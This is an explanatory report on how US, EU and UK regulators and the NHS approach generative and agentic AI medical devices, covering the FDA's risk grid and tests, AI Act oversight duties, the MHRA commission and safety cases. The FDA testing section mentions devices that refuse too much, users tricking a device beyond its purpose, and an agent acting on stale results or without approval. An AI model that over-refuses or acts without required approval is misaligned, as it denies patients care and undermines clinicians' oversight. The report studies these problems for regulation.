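The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026. Its 26 questions show what the agency is considering, but the document is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no requirements for companies. It proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

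The paper contains a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, ranging from providing information without directing any action, to directing an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The table uses the FDA's examples, as summarized by Innolitics.

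| What the software does | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A risk score for a future heart attack provides information without directing an action, while a strongly worded recommendation to go to the emergency department directs one. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the recommendation less directive. The FDA would also judge a chatbot on whole conversations, because one that begins with general facts may end by telling a patient what to do. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would missing people who need to go.

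The FDA is considering rating some software for patients as riskier, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It may do the same for measurements and laboratory results, whose basis users often cannot check, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

The grid is a sensible start, but Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part would require, how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or which software counts as a device. The potassium agent also has no single position on the grid, because its risk varies from patient to patient. The FDA could solve this by rating an agent by its risk to the most vulnerable patients it is allowed to treat, which would give makers a reason to exclude those patients.

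The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns against sharp boundaries between categories. If slightly different wording moves a product into a much stricter category, companies will change the wording instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but this objection is sound. The Chamber also asks for worked examples from different areas of medicine, which would help hospitals compare products.

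### Ten things to test

Ordinary software can be tested on a representative set of inputs with known correct outputs, but a generative device accepts almost any input, so nobody can test every case. The FDA's approach is to test the device's abilities, much as medical boards examine physicians without asking about every patient they might meet. The first stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, tests the product on prepared cases before patients use it. Makers would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, and choose from ten elements according to the product's use and risk.

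| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Whether it escalates in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Staying within its limits | Whether users can trick or pressure it into tasks outside its purpose, or whether it refuses too much |
| Knowing when it is uncertain | Whether it is falsely confident, and whether it defers to a clinician |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether it follows current guidelines and recognizes drug interactions |
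| Gathering information | Whether it asks the right questions before settling on a diagnosis |
| Working with numbers | Whether it converts units, adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and notices impossible values |
| Communicating | Whether patients understand it, and whether it encourages too much trust |
| Reliability | Whether repeated or reworded questions get consistent answers |
| Performance across groups | Whether accuracy varies with age, dialect, accent or literacy |
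| Agentic competence | Whether it plans safely, notices when a tool fails, and stops for a person before an irreversible action |

The last element matters most for limited supervision. A tester could make the record system return an error when the potassium agent requests a blood test. A safe agent would try again or alert a nurse, while an unsafe one might use last week's result. The tester could also check whether the agent requests approval before starting an infusion.

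But that element covers several abilities that can fail separately. An agent might plan well but overlook tool failures, and a good average score could hide this. The FDA has asked whether agents need additional evaluation because they take several steps and leave fewer chances for human review. They probably do, since a test of single answers would miss errors that build up over several steps.

Public benchmarks are less useful if a model saw the questions in training, most models already score near the top, or the cases don't resemble the patients a hospital treats. The FDA is considering whether independent organizations could maintain the test data and run some of the tests. It would also allow a language model to grade answers if the grader were independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model being tested. Independence would reduce conflicts of interest, but the grader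 and the tested model could still make the same mistakes.

### Five ways to confirm the results

Good benchmark scores may not carry over to a busy ward, so the second stage tests the product in more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigor and of patients' exposure to the device:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on information from past patients.
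2. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic or hospital, but its outputs do not affect care.
3. With standardized patients, trained actors present symptoms to the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial, researchers follow patients whose care involves the device.

Not every device would need a prospective study. That is reasonable for a tool that summarizes notes, but the less demanding methods are less suited to agents. Shadow deployment, for example, can test an agent's first decision well, but researchers learn much less from it about a sequence of decisions. Suppose the potassium agent would have ordered 40 mEq at 9 a.m., but the physician orders 20. The noon blood test then shows the effect of the physician's dose, so the agent bases its next decision on that result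 rather than on the effect of the dose it would have ordered.

Studies with actors, like Google's test of AMIE, avoid this problem and can include rare emergencies, but they can't show whether a treatment worked. Only a prospective study would measure what happened to patients whom an agent treated by itself.

When a case has no single right answer, the FDA suggests that researchers compare the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. These standards could lead to very different decisions. About half of clinicians do better than the median, so a device that only matches it could lower the quality of care in a hospital with excellent staff, but greatly improve it at night in a hospital with no specialist on duty.

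### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Makers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for "drift", which is a decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change. The agency also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this monitoring.

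Innolitics, a consultancy, supports trading studies before sale for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics's clients would save money under this policy, but the consultancy is right that testing one version provides little evidence about the next.

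The main argument against the trade is that monitoring protects only patients treated after it finds a problem, so earlier patients bear the extra risk. If a device makes no serious errors in 3,000 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%. After only 300 error-free cases, the limit is 1%. If the device then treats 20,000 patients before the first review, up to 20 could suffer a serious error if it was tested on 3,000 cases, and up to 200 if it was tested on 300.

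The trade would therefore be much safer if the FDA limited how many patients a new device could treat before its first review, as Utah does for companies that prescribe with AI. The agency would also need the power to stop sales quickly. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers. It adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

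Industry groups may not accept more monitoring in exchange for less testing before sale. In comments on an earlier FDA request about AI devices, the trade association AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and argued that existing quality rules were robust, according to MedTech Dive. If the FDA reduced testing before sale but left monitoring mostly to companies' judgment, patients would lose one protection without gaining the other.

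### Since comments closed

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and it appears to have issued no draft guidance by early December. Rick Abramson, who directs its digital health center, has said that the agency aims to issue formal guidance on generative AI in general and on particular topics. This could take a long time, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and a plan in 2021, and key guidance came years later, as Covington points out.

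Congress may act separately. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). Comments on the draft were due December 1. Cassidy is about to lose his chairmanship of the Senate health committee, so the draft's prospects are uncertain.

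### Licensing AI as a clinician

Some physicians and health policy scholars want to license AI like a doctor, not just test it like one. In the discussion paper, the FDA cites a licensing framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in JAMA in 2026. Human licensing combines training, examinations, supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting. An AI agent might similarly have to pass examinations and then work under supervision before receiving permission to handle certain conditions by itself. A regulator could later restrict or withdraw that permission.

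Licensing fits general agents better than ordinary device law does. A device application describes a particular use, but a general agent might deal with a rash, a cough and a prescription in one conversation. Licensing would also base permission to work alone on experience under supervision, instead of on one decision before sale.

There are serious objections, however. The Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to test specific tasks and avoid the word "competency", because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. An examination works for physicians partly because a person who can answer hard questions about the heart can almost certainly read a clock and recognize the right patient. Software can pass the same examination and still fail at these simple tasks, so examiners would have to test each of them separately.

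Licensing AI agents is also difficult because many hospitals can use copies of the same agent. A physician with a bad prescribing habit may affect a few thousand patients, but a fault in an agent used by 500 hospitals could affect all 500 on the same day. A correction can also reach every copy at once, which is an advantage over retraining physicians. A license would have to apply to a particular version, and a major update should require a new assessment. A regulator can discipline a physician personally, but withdrawing an agent's license affects only the company behind it. The law would have to specify who is responsible for the agent's decisions.

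The FDA writes that human credentialing inspires its approach to AI "at a high level" and that it would adapt the idea to device law, but it has not proposed to license AI. A House bill from January 2025 would go further by allowing AI to qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it, as ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reported. The bill went to a committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

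### What falls to states and hospitals

States license physicians, nurses and pharmacists and define what counts as practicing medicine. An agent that diagnoses and prescribes without supervision may therefore need permission from both a state and the FDA. Utah's waivers provide only state permission. A company with FDA clearance could still lack permission in a state that reserves prescribing for humans. Federal health officials fear this overlap could slow adoption and are working to prevent a conflict, according to UA.News' *FDA and CMS seek to avoid regulatory gridlock over medical AI*, a summary of a STAT News report.

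Hospitals have mostly voluntary guidance. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, tell patients when AI is involved, protect data, monitor the quality of AI tools, report safety problems confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff. Hospitals do not have to follow it to be accredited. The American Medical Association's October 2026 framework for agents is also voluntary. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that industry groups have written such guidance because there is no federal regulation of agents.

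The Joint Commission's advice on monitoring is the most useful part of its guidance for limited supervision, because a tool that worked well elsewhere may fail with a hospital's own patients and records. It is also among the most expensive parts to follow. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to an FDA request about measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The association, which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7. A small rural hospital may have nobody who can test AI tools, whereas a large academic hospital may have a team for it.

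### Who notices when the model changes

People disagree about who should monitor AI after a hospital starts using it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening." She thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

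Suppose a developer updates its language model, and the potassium agent built on that model begins to miss some low results. The developer does not make the medical device and may not know that the agent exists. If the agent places orders itself, its maker is responsible for it under device law, but may not notice the change until a hospital complains. The hospital may not notice either, because a missed result produces no order for anyone to question.

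If the agent only drafts orders and qualifies for the decision support exemption, it receives even less outside supervision. The FDA does not review it, the state licenses the physician but not the software, and the Joint Commission's advice on monitoring is voluntary. The physician is responsible for the drafts they sign, but nobody has a clear duty to check for orders the agent should have drafted but didn't.

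The FDA has suggested one partial remedy for changes to the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency, including commitments to notify device makers of updates, and device makers could refer to that file in their own applications. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement for suppliers of ingredients such as gel capsules. But the agency acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A hospital or device maker could get more reliable protection by buying a model only if the contract guarantees advance notice of updates and lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

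## Which rules apply in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

No general rule in EU or UK law requires a clinician to approve each decision that medical AI makes. The EU's AI Act will require makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but this requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The UK still applies device rules that predate modern AI. Its government accepted 44 recommendations for reform in October 2026 but has not yet turned them into law.

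### How the EU classifies medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices by risk, from lowest to highest, into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a Class I program can usually declare for itself that the product meets the rules. For the higher classes, a notified body, which is an independent organization that a government authorizes to assess products, must examine the maker's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark.

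Rule 11 of the regulation determines the class of most medical software. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Many missed diagnoses could kill someone, so a literal reading would put much diagnostic software in Class III. The EU guidance MDCG 2019-11 offers a more workable version, which bases the class on both the patient's condition and the importance of the software's output.

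| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Under Rule 11 and this table, the classification does not depend on whether a clinician checks the output, which is a major difference from US law. In the United States, the potassium agent may fall outside device law if it only drafts orders and shows the physician the basis for each one. In the EU, the same agent would probably be a medical device of at least Class IIa, so its maker would need a notified body even if a physician signed every draft. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device.

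An agent that placed the orders itself could fall into Class III, since very low potassium can be a critical condition. If it also controlled an infusion pump, a separate rule on closed-loop systems would probably put it in that class anyway.

The regulation has no article on human oversight, but it limits how much a maker can rely on users to catch mistakes. The maker must first reduce risks through design, then add protections such as alarms, and only then turn to warnings and training. If the agent sometimes picks the wrong patient and the maker can fix this, telling physicians in the manual to check the name is not enough.

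The clinical evidence must also match the intended use. A company that sells software to close cases without human review has to show that the software is safe when used that way, and ChestLink's CE mark shows that this is possible. Other laws can be stricter. The EU's radiation directive makes a medical practitioner responsible for evaluating the result of each exposure, and the British rule that prevents hospitals from using ChestLink autonomously comes from that directive.

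### What Article 14 demands of makers

The AI Act adds a second set of rules. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which is the case for most AI devices in Class IIa and above. It also lists certain high-risk uses separately, including emergency triage.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The maker can build them into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The people in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

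1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret its output correctly.
4. Decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The fifth ability, stopping the system safely, is hard to provide because a surgical robot that stops while gripping an artery may not be in a safe state. A stop button for the potassium agent would also have to stop orders already on their way to the pharmacy, or the agent's last mistakes would still go ahead.

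Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no numerical standard for it. A system whose reviewers catch 30% of its errors and one whose reviewers catch 90% could both have every feature on the list. Tests with planted errors could reveal the difference, but the article does not explicitly require them.

### Could review after action satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 does not explicitly require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, and its drafters probably did not intend it to. They wrote that oversight should match the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if every system had to wait for approval. They also included the power to "reverse" an output, and a person can reverse only something that has already happened. The strongest evidence is that the article requires prior approval in one specific case, which would be unnecessary if it already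 required approval of everything. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, until at least two people have separately verified it.

However, the article requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimize risks and be possible while the system is in use. A physician who reads Monday's decisions on Friday is too late to prevent or minimize any harm already done to Monday's patients.

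The most sensible reading is that review after action can be enough when the reviewer can still undo the decision and someone can stop the system in the meantime. Suppose software discharges a patient with a suspicious mole and a dermatologist reviews a photograph of it two days later. The hospital can call the patient back, and a two-day delay rarely matters for skin cancer. A review the next morning would be too late for an overnight potassium infusion, so the agent would need live monitoring or prior approval.

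Having no routine review is harder to defend, because if nobody sees individual cases, nobody can decide "in any particular situation" to disregard the output, except when a patient complains. A maker could still argue that strict limits, deferral and regular sample checks are proportionate for a low-risk task. Courts have not had to settle this because the duty does not yet apply.

### What Article 26 demands of hospitals

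A hospital that uses a high-risk system has its own duties as the deployer under Article 26. It must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

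"Support" and "authority" may prove the most useful words in the article. A physician who has half an hour to review 60 drafts arguably lacks the support that the law requires, even if well trained. A nurse who can see a doubtful order but is not allowed to cancel it lacks authority.

The instructions also limit how far a hospital can relax supervision. If they require a physician to approve each order, a hospital that lets orders go through automatically breaks Article 26. The hospital may also take on the maker's legal duties if the change counts as a substantial modification of the system.

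Article 26 has weaker rules on informing patients. Deployers must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system only if the system is on the separate list of uses and helps make decisions about them. This duty would therefore cover an emergency triage program but not a device that clears patients' X-rays. That difference is hard to justify, since Brown and Yamoah's concern about uninformed patients applies to X-rays too.

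### The Digital Omnibus and the argument over two laws

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed these duties. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

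Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Device makers wanted this change. They argue that the Medical Device Regulation already requires risk management, clinical evidence, an outside assessment and monitoring after sale, so the AI Act makes them document much of the same work again. They also warn that notified bodies are short of staff, and that a second set of rules will delay useful products or keep small companies out of Europe.

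Uncertainty adds to the cost. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe has told the Commission that its draft guidelines on high-risk AI could create legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules. The potassium agent would be such a device if it used a language model to find the blood test and a fixed formula to calculate the dose. Its maker would need to know whether the Act's requirements also apply to the formula, which has no training data to document.

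The case for keeping both laws is that they cover different things. The device regulation focuses on the manufacturer, and does not mention automation bias or require the hospital to give reviewers authority and support. Article 26 of the AI Act places duties on the deployer, such as a hospital. The Act also requires makers to examine whether their training data suit the patients the system will treat. The overlap is smaller than the phrase "double regulation" implies, because the Act lets a maker combine the documents for both laws, and the device assessment also covers the AI requirements.

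Both sides have a point, but mostly about different problems. Duplicate paperwork is a good reason to merge forms and publish clear standards, but not to drop the oversight duties, which matter most for software that acts before anyone has checked it.

### What protects patients until 2028

Until then, EU patients depend mainly on the Medical Device Regulation for protection. Makers must monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died. Patients have weaker protection with some older software, which can stay on sale until the end of 2028 based on approvals or declarations under earlier rules, provided that its maker met certain deadlines and has not significantly changed its design or purpose.

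Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, patients can also generally refuse to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision to send someone home without treatment could qualify. When such a decision uses health data, the hospital normally needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that permits it. The rule may still apply when a physician signs whatever the software proposes, because the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily.

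New EU rules on product liability also cover software, but compensation comes only after the harm.

When the AI Act's duties start in August 2028, high-risk systems already on the market will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore start selling an agent in July 2028 and keep it largely outside Article 14 for as long as its design stays much the same. This could discourage the company from improving it. However, agents built on language models change so often that many would probably lose the exemption quickly.

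### What the MHRA can do now

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. The rules for Great Britain date from 2002 and are based on EU directives that the EU has since replaced. Northern Ireland follows the newer EU device regulation, and Great Britain accepts many devices that carry a CE mark.

Great Britain's older rules put much medical software in Class I, where makers assess their own products. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that an independent commission found many AI-enabled devices in this class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. A program that needs a notified body's assessment in the EU may therefore need only its maker's declaration in Great Britain.

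Some software falls outside device law partly because a person will check its output. The MHRA does not regulate voice software that only transcribes consultations, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN. The agency advises hospitals to consider what practices they need to use such software safely. The experiments with drafted messages to patients suggest that clinicians will miss some errors when they review this output.

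The MHRA can demand information from a company, order it to correct a fault, suspend sales and require a recall. Courts can punish serious breaches as crimes. Since June 2025, makers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. But the agency regulates products and has little authority over how hospitals supervise them, which is covered by NHS clinical safety standards and health service inspectors.

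### The National Commission's proposals

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) highlights four of the recommended changes.

The first is staged authorization, which the MHRA compares to the "L-plates" on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits until it proved safe enough for fuller authorization. HTN adds that these hospitals would have to show they were ready for AI. The idea resembles Utah's pilots, but it would apply to medical devices across the country, and the regulator would decide when a system moved to the next stage.

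In the early stages, supervising a learner system would give clinicians more to check, yet many hospitals want AI because they are short of clinicians. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a charity that worked with the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

The second change is continuous monitoring of devices throughout their working life. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, said an AI system's performance can change once it is in routine use. His company monitors AI for NHS hospitals and would gain from such a rule, but the claim is plausible, since patients, equipment and software all change. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* points out that monitoring would burden hospitals, which would have to collect performance data and respond to them.

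The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including incidents. Clinicians can already report problems with AI-enabled devices through the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting harm from medicines and devices, but many don't know this, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. If few staff report problems, the search results could mislead people, since a device with no recorded incidents might be safe or might have had incidents that nobody reported. The search tool would be more informative if it also showed how many patients each device had been used on.

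Finally, the Commission recommends stronger enforcement, including fines for makers that break the rules. Fines would give the MHRA an option between issuing a warning and withdrawing a product that patients may depend on.

### Autonomous agents in the Commission's work

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare planned to consider a paper on agentic AI in April, according to its *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026). Later minutes, described in HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026), show that the paper proposed tiers of regulation based on how autonomous an agent is. The commissioners liked the tiers but asked for further work on what other factors should count. They also advised that agents should progress as health professionals do, proving themselves on simpler work before taking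 on riskier activities.

Regulatory tiers should depend on more than an agent's autonomy. Tiers based on autonomy alone would put stricter rules on an agent that books routine appointments by itself than on one that drafts chemotherapy orders for a clinician to sign.

Those minutes record a discussion, and the main proposals in September were more general. The MHRA's announcement describes staged authorization for "new AI models" but no separate scheme for agents. It stresses that the public wants meaningful human oversight, but does not define "meaningful" or say whether a check after the agent has acted would count. If full authorization allowed a system to work without routine review, the MHRA would have to decide how much evidence to require before granting it.

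### What respondents and the public wanted

The Commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. It also reports that 65% wanted more monitoring after sale and 61% considered clinical evidence requirements insufficient. Depending on the group, 77% to 88% said that liability law was insufficient or had significant gaps.

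People choose whether to answer a call for evidence, and dissatisfied people may be more likely to reply, so the figures do not measure opinion across the NHS. But industry respondents were critical too. Two-thirds of them said that the framework restricts innovation, according to *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a statement from the technology trade association techUK. This is compatible with the worry about safety, because rules written for devices that rarely change can slow updates to a good product while letting a doubtful one onto the market on its maker's word.

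The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos studied the public's views in more depth through workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. Accuracy was the participants' top priority, and they considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. They also wanted regulation to be proportionate to the risks and no group of patients to receive worse care. Seventy-eight people are too few to show what share of the public holds each view, but workshops give participants time to learn about a subject before they judge it.

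Accuracy and human oversight conflict when reviewers introduce more errors than they remove. The participants' ranking suggests that accuracy should then come first, but participants may also value oversight for other reasons, such as having a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said that patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want clear accountability if things go wrong.

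### The government's reply

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English healthcare, published *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) on the day the Commission's report came out. HSSIB noted that the Commission had drawn on four expert working groups and on evidence from patients, professionals and industry.

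The government replied on 6 October. In MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), it accepted all 44 recommendations. This changed no law immediately, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), which gives the main dates:

- By December 2026, the MHRA is to publish draft guidance on predetermined change control plans, which the FDA already uses.
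- By spring 2027, it is to consult on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it, and to publish a timetable for the other reforms.

The government has also accepted some recommendations without committing to carry them out. On enforcement, it agreed only that the MHRA should explore additional powers, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA will also "explore" staged authorization. Gowling WLG expects the government to change the definitions and classes of devices through secondary legislation, which ministers can make without a full act of Parliament.

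A larger change may come from the government's proposed health bill. It would create the power to set up a licensing system for devices, including AI, according to Arnold & Porter. The MHRA could then assess products itself instead of relying on approved bodies, the private organizations that are the British equivalent of notified bodies. This would suit staged authorization, because the agency that granted the first stage could also see the monitoring data and decide on the next. The MHRA would also need many more staff who can evaluate AI.

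The new classification could leave some hospital agents less regulated than they are now. The MHRA is considering exempting certain software, and techUK welcomed the Commission's call to clarify when administrative tools and some low-risk decision support are not medical devices. A bed assignment agent would probably remain outside device law. The MHRA also plans to classify products using more than the maker's stated purpose, with factors such as what the product does and where people use it. If it applies this strictly, a company could not avoid regulation just by calling a triage agent a scheduling tool.

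## How is a safety case made for a hospital AI agent?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. To make one for a hospital AI agent, a team lists the ways the agent could harm a patient, adds controls for each, and gathers evidence that the controls work. Established methods cover most of this work, and NHS standards already require safety cases for health software in England. But these methods suit a fixed model with one narrow task better than an agent that reads free text, runs on another company's model and works on the same patients as other agents.

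### Claim, argument, evidence and context

The claim is what the team wants to establish, such as "the potassium agent is acceptably safe on adult wards". The context is the conditions under which the claim holds, including the patients, the permitted doses and the software version. The argument divides the claim into smaller ones that someone can check, such as "an order cannot reach the wrong patient's chart". Evidence, such as test results and incident records, supports each smaller claim.

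Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles contain claims, circles refer to evidence, and diamonds mark branches that nobody has developed yet. The diamonds let a reader see at once how much of the argument is missing.

A test score is much less informative than a safety case. Suppose the potassium agent completes 980 of 1,000 test tasks correctly. Its score would be 98% whether the 20 failures were late orders or tenfold overdoses. The score also doesn't show what would stop a wrong order on the ward. In a safety case, the score would be one piece of evidence, and the team would have to explain what it supports. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that evaluations of healthcare agents favor technical benchmarks over safety in the setting where people use the agents, a gap that a safety case should fill.

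Safety cases come from other dangerous industries, and are mandatory in the UK's defense, nuclear and railway sectors. The US FDA has asked infusion pump makers to submit them, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

### Managing risk under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and much of the evidence in a device's safety case comes from following it. The manufacturer works through these steps:

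1. Identify the hazards and the chains of events by which each could hurt someone.
2. Estimate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.
3. Compare each risk with criteria for acceptable risk, set in advance.
4. Reduce the risks that are too high, in the same order as under EU device law, with design first and warnings last.
5. Check that the controls work and have not created new hazards, and weigh the remaining risk against the benefit.
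6. Collect information after sale and revise the earlier estimates.

The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two manufacturers could both follow it and accept very different error rates. The likelihood of harm is also hard to estimate for AI, because error rates differ between hospitals.

### Hazard logs and clinical safety officers in the NHS

England has two further standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organizations that deploy their products. The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS advice website, explains that a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971 must still follow DCB0129 where it applies, because some NHS duties go beyond the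 international standard.

One of these duties is to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the product as safe to use. Another is to keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, severity and controls. According to the PRSB, a body that writes standards for care records, the process usually starts with a workshop to identify hazards. The team then enters them in the log, which becomes the basis of the safety case.

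The hospital needs its own log because some hazards arise only there. The maker of the potassium agent might list "agent reads an old blood test", but a hospital whose two laboratories use different names for the same test would have to add that mismatch as a cause. Under the *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* from Concentric Health, a supplier of consent software, the hospital reviews the supplier's documents, records local controls and remaining risks, and updates the log while the product is in use.

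These standards also cover health software that is not a medical device. A bed assignment program, for example, is probably a health IT system under the NHS standards. If so, its hazard log should include long waits in the emergency department.

NHS bodies must currently "have regard to" the two standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply, even though the standards are described as "mandatory". Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. A duty to comply with information standards took effect in July 2025, and since February 2026 such standards can also bind IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the two standards.

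That revision is under way. NHS England began its review in December 2024, partly because of AI, as Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported. In 11 focus groups held between January and July 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all supported keeping the requirements mandatory. They also found serious gaps in areas including AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after a product goes live, and considered current enforcement too weak.

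A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England asked whether riskier products should face more requirements, whether the standards should cover connections to other companies' systems, and whether people without a clinical registration could become safety officers. Allowing this could help with agents, since a safety engineer may understand an agent's failures better than many clinicians do. But the officer also has to judge how badly a failure would hurt a patient, so a hospital would probably need both engineering and clinical expertise.

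### AMLAS, for the part that learns

The NHS standards require a safety case but offer little help with software that learns from data. Researchers at the University of York have written a method for this. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scope.** The team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. A fixed rule or a human check elsewhere may reduce the burden on the component, but the team has to allow for automation bias.
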